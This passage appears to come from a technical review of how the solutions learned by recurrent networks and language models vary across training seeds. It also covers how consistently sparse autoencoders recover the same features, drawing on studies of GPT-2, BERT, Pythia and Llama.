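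Averaging may also contribute. 256 coins can land in vastly more ways than 64, but the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 3 percentage points with 256 coins and 6 with 64. If a network's dynamics depend mainly on averages across its hidden units, the dynamics should also vary less between wide networks than between narrow ones, even though the weights of a wide network can be arranged in more ways.

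In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found some of the solutions that ordinary training misses. They first trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, using ten seeds at each of four sizes of starting weights. Training consistently produced the familiar solution for each task, such as a cube of stable fixed points for storing three bits.

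Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks, penalizing them when a weighted sum of their hidden activity could predict the first network's activity. They excluded from the penalty the part of the activity that determines the output, since any successful network needs it. If they had instead penalized predicting a new network's activity from the first network's, the new network could have reduced the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

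The first alternative network for storing bits had no stable fixed points for the eight combinations and relied on oscillations instead. Its output was slightly less accurate than that of the ordinary networks. But on a task that required remembering an angle, an alternative network did better than the ordinary ones when the noise was high and the memory period was long, and worse when the memory period was short. These differences suggest that the alternatives were distinct solutions rather than variations of the usual one.

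In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from a trained network instead. Their method changes the weights in directions that barely affect the output, corrects any error with a few training steps, and repeats. They applied it to networks with 64 hidden units that stored three bits. In one altered network, the eight fixed points disappeared. The hidden activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that did not affect the output, much like the spare unit in the one-bit example.

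When the researchers steered the changes towards different representations or dynamics, the altered networks differed more from the original than independently trained networks did. Their accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent, but some were less robust to disturbances or lost stored information during long delays. The method preserves the output only approximately and on a chosen set of inputs, so the altered networks were not always equivalent solutions.

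Huang, Ostrow and colleagues also studied image classifiers, estimating the share of weight directions in which a small step leaves the outputs almost unchanged. This share grew with network width and shrank as the number of image classes increased. They take this result and the earlier finding about recurrent networks to mean that larger networks have more solutions nearby but training reaches a narrower set of them.

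The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its two halves comes from different kinds of network. Neither study measured both the available solutions and the variety reached by training as it widened the same recurrent networks. A large share of harmless directions also doesn't mean there are many strategies, since splitting a hidden unit creates such directions without changing the strategy.

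In a plain-language account of the study of 3,400 networks, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend that neuroscientists use larger networks, harder tasks or penalties to find shared mechanisms, and smaller or lazier networks to model differences between individuals. Training several networks is useful in either case. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, the group of units behind one rhythm stayed relatively independent in most runs, while other internal structure varied.

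When networks trained from different random seeds reach the same solution, that doesn't show that the task requires it, because the networks all share a training procedure that brains probably don't use. Qian and Pehlevan cite a 2025 study by Pagan and colleagues in which many networks trained on a decision task covered only one part of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

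## Language models and the sparse autoencoders used to read them

Researchers can train a small recurrent network thousands of times, but each extra training run of a language model is expensive, so comparisons between seeds cover few runs, mostly of models much smaller than the ones people use. Researchers who look for features in a language model usually train another network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activity. The features they find also depend on the autoencoder's own seed and number of hidden units.

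### Hidden units with counterparts

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual hidden units recur across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, at each of two sizes. For each hidden unit in one copy, they calculated how strongly its activity over 100 million tokens correlated with that of every hidden unit in each of the other four copies. They then took the highest correlation from each of those four copies and averaged them.

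With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be fairly high even if no unit has the same role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore got a baseline by replacing the units in each layer with random mixtures of them and repeating the search. A unit counted as having counterparts if its average correlation exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a unit with an average of 0.70 and a baseline of 0.30 would not qualify.

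In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 hidden units (1.3 per cent) qualified as having counterparts, compared with 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that counterparts may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and hidden units, so size can't explain the difference between those two.

The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. But a unit with a close match in one copy usually had one in the others, so the result doesn't depend much on which copies they compared.

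Many of the units with counterparts had recognisable roles. Some responded to a particular word or to places in Canada, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own units. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that units with counterparts appear early in training, that over 80 per cent of them still have counterparts at the next stage examined, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

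The mix of roles was more reproducible than the individual units. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, units that make a group of related tokens more likely became common after the middle layers, and units that make such a group less likely outnumbered them near the end. Theory predicts this sort of agreement between wide networks that learn features, but not this particular pattern.

The 95 to 99 per cent of units without counterparts may still help represent features that the models share. If features are in superposition, two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of units, and comparing single units would miss the match.

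### The same test score, different answers elsewhere

Models' behaviour can also vary even when a standard test shows little difference. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Each run began with the same pretrained weights, and they varied only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

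On the standard test, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the questions on average. The researchers then used sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of sentence for which this shortcut fails, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

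| Sentence type | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Added prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

All the models failed on passives, so a single run would have been a good guide to how the others handled them, but a poor guide to the other two types. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the models would have varied even more if pretraining had also been repeated.

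*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The models that used sentence structure and those that relied on matching words lay in separate valleys of the error landscape. In fully lazy training the landscape is a single bowl, so fine-tuning can't have been entirely lazy here, although it is often nearly lazy.

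### Fifty Pythia models

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining of Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, to compare ten seeds at each size. Within each size, the architecture and text were the same, but the seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

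Models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A simple classifier could also extract similar amounts of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from their hidden activity. This information developed in much the same way at every model size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes on three measures, so a small model would have been a good guide to when a larger one acquired it.

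Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and models choose each option equally often, two models agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. That is still more agreement than similar accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 60 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would have a kappa of only about 0.2.

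Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, early in training, when the models still answered badly. The researchers suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at that stage, so agreement between seeds doesn't always mean that the models have learned the same thing.

Two of the ten largest models, which had 410 million weights each, were also clear outliers. Their error rose suddenly during training and they finished with lower accuracy than the rest. Statistics of the weights showed that these runs had departed from the usual course well before their test scores fell, but predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A study that trained only one model of this size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier.

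*PolyPythias* gives good evidence that average performance and accessible information are similar across seeds at these sizes. It doesn't compare individual hidden units or identify the models' strategies.

### A network for reading another network

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features that no single hidden unit represents. It is itself a network with one hidden layer, trained by back-propagation. Its input x is the list of activities at one point in the language model for one token, and its task is to rebuild that list:

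f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x' = W_dec·f + b_dec

Its hidden units are usually called latents, which distinguishes them from the language model's own units, and the whole set is called a dictionary. Column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the basic version, training minimises

L = |x − x'|² + λ·Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so it favours few active latents for each token. Training fixes the length of every direction at 1, since otherwise shrinking the activities and enlarging W_dec could reduce the penalty. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents.

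The researcher chooses the number of latents, and usually makes it much larger than the number of inputs because of superposition. In the earlier pentagon example, five features share two dimensions. An autoencoder with five latents can give each feature its own latent, so an input with one feature needs only one active latent, but one with two latents would have to represent most of the features as mixtures. Sparsity makes the extra latents informative, because without it a large network could copy its input in countless ways that reveal nothing about features.

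### Splitting and combining

Increasing the number of latents can add missing features, but it can also split one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an example in 2023, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

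Splitting a feature can reduce the error more than adding a missing one. Suppose two kinds of base64 text produce activity of length 1 in directions 30 degrees apart. One latent midway between them leaves a squared error of sin²(15°) = 0.067 each time either kind appears, and a second latent removes this error without increasing the number active at once. A feature missing from the dictionary, also of length 1 and at right angles to the existing directions, leaves an error of 1 each time it appears. Ignoring the penalty, the next latent reduces the error more by splitting base64 than by adding the missing feature if base64 text is more than 15 times as common as that feature.

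Latents can also combine features. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for a blue square, but a dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, the two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single "blue square" latent has an activity of √2 and incurs about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours nine latents, even though the model represents only six features.

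### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared eight dictionaries for the same GPT-2 small layer, which has 768 activities per token.

| Latents | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
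| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The error was still falling at the largest size. To see what the extra latents did, the researchers used a method they call stitching, which inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an inserted latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the combined dictionary is probably representing the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead.

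Whether a latent improved the reconstruction depended largely on its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) to the latents in the smaller dictionary. Latents whose similarity to every one of them was below 0.7 tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no match at or above that threshold among the 768 in the next size down. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. For example, one of the 657 latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary did particularly badly on text where that latent was active.

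To test whether latents could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one dictionary. The new autoencoder described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the original from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

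These decompositions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. They show that many latents have recognisable parts, but not that the language model itself uses those parts.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights learn the same features. They kept the language model, the data and the order of the data the same. They then paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the incoming weights and once using the outgoing weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

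Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, shared only 30 per cent of their latents by this definition. Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Directions as much as 45 degrees apart can pass the threshold, so an especially strict test doesn't explain these low percentages. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight.

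Unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher could describe such a latent accurately and still not find it again after retraining the autoencoder.

Longer training increased the overlap. More latents reduced it, as did allowing more of them to be active at once. Huang and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in recurrent networks, whose dynamics became more alike with more hidden units. One likely reason for the difference is that the recurrent comparison allowed rotations of the whole layer, while Paulo and Belrose matched individual units. A larger dictionary also has more ways to split and combine features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that older methods for learning dictionaries had similar trouble, mostly because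 they too used many more entries than dimensions.

Earlier studies found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite previous findings of more than 90 per cent overlap in GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLUs with a penalty on activity. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that such dictionaries agree more than TopK ones, so the disagreement comes largely from the training procedure.

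### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if any latent in that run had an outgoing direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Just over half were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent.

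The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but neither result describes sparse autoencoders in general. The studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only outgoing directions.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still changed the language model's predictions much less.

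They also compared types of autoencoder on the same activity. JumpReLU, in the table below, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Type | Average number active | Variation reconstructed (%) | Stable latents (%) | Unstable latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83 | 81 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88 | 62 | 3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89 | 52 | 10 |

All three types had 16,384 latents, so the number of hidden units doesn't determine how reproducible their roles are. The most reproducible type gave the least accurate reconstruction in this comparison.

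As a control, the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A plausible description alone therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the language model learned, so it is useful to check whether the latent recurs.

### Matching groups instead of single latents

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activity. Suppose some of the activity varies freely within a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the autoencoders appear to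 have no latents in common.

An experiment with artificial data produced this effect. Of 100 known features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same subspace.

This is good evidence that such ambiguity can cause instability, although the researchers don't claim that it explains every case. The subspace in GPT-2 is also large, so knowing it reveals rather little about any particular feature within it. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available.

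Smaller groups of latents may be more useful. Leask and colleagues mention that GPT-2's latents for the days of the week together reconstruct a cycle, much like the circles in networks that learn modular addition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how latents can tile such a continuous shape, each covering a small, overlapping part. In artificial data, the researchers could recover the shapes by grouping latents after training. Two dictionaries might divide the same circle at different points, so it would be better to compare the whole circle than the individual latents.

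### Training for agreement

Others would prefer to make the latents more consistent. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, and shows that a TopK autoencoder trained on language-model activity can reach 0.80 on its measure of agreement. That measure averages the similarity of matched latents, so it isn't comparable with a percentage of shared latents. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60 per cent of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

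Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept those most likely to recur and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. They also list methods by other groups that tie latents to examples in the data or train them in a fixed order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more drastic approach, which fine-tunes the language model so that its activity fits a fixed dictionary. This makes the description easier to recover, but it then applies to the altered model.

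Agreement between training runs is a weak goal on its own, because using the same seed every time would produce perfect agreement without making any latent more accurate. A training procedure could also increase agreement by consistently favouring one of several equally good descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose conclude instead that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. This is reasonable for detecting or steering a particular behaviour, but it doesn't help to show that a model has no harmful feature, since that requires a complete list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that no general theorem guarantees such a list, and that a feature may be missing from a dictionary because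 of the layer, the data or the number of latents.

### What one feature in one dictionary supports

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies. It assesses separately whether latents have clear meanings, whether they reflect the model's mechanism and whether they are useful for changing its behaviour. The Einstein latent illustrates why these three questions need different evidence.

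If the latent is active on text about Einstein and rarely on other text, and this pattern holds for text the researcher didn't use to describe it, then GPT-2's activity at that layer distinguishes Einstein from other subjects. This conclusion about the model's representation holds even if another dictionary expresses the same information through several latents. If removing the latent's direction changes what GPT-2 predicts about Einstein, then the model's output also depends on activity in that direction. Neither result shows that GPT-2 represents Einstein as a single unit, because a "scientist" latent and a "Germany" latent might together account for the same activity.

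Retraining the autoencoder with a different seed tests whether a latent depends on the seed. When retraining takes too much compute, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a way to estimate the result from six statistics of a single run. The best predictor of the six is how crowded a latent is by its neighbours. A latent that recurs across seeds is a safer basis for claims about the language model, but these autoencoders were all trained on the same GPT-2 model.

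To extend the claim to another language model, a researcher has to train a dictionary on each model. If the dictionaries differ, the cause could be the models or the autoencoders, so the researcher also needs to know how much two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. The large Llama dictionaries shared only 30 per cent of their latents between seeds, and at that rate two identical language models could look mostly different.
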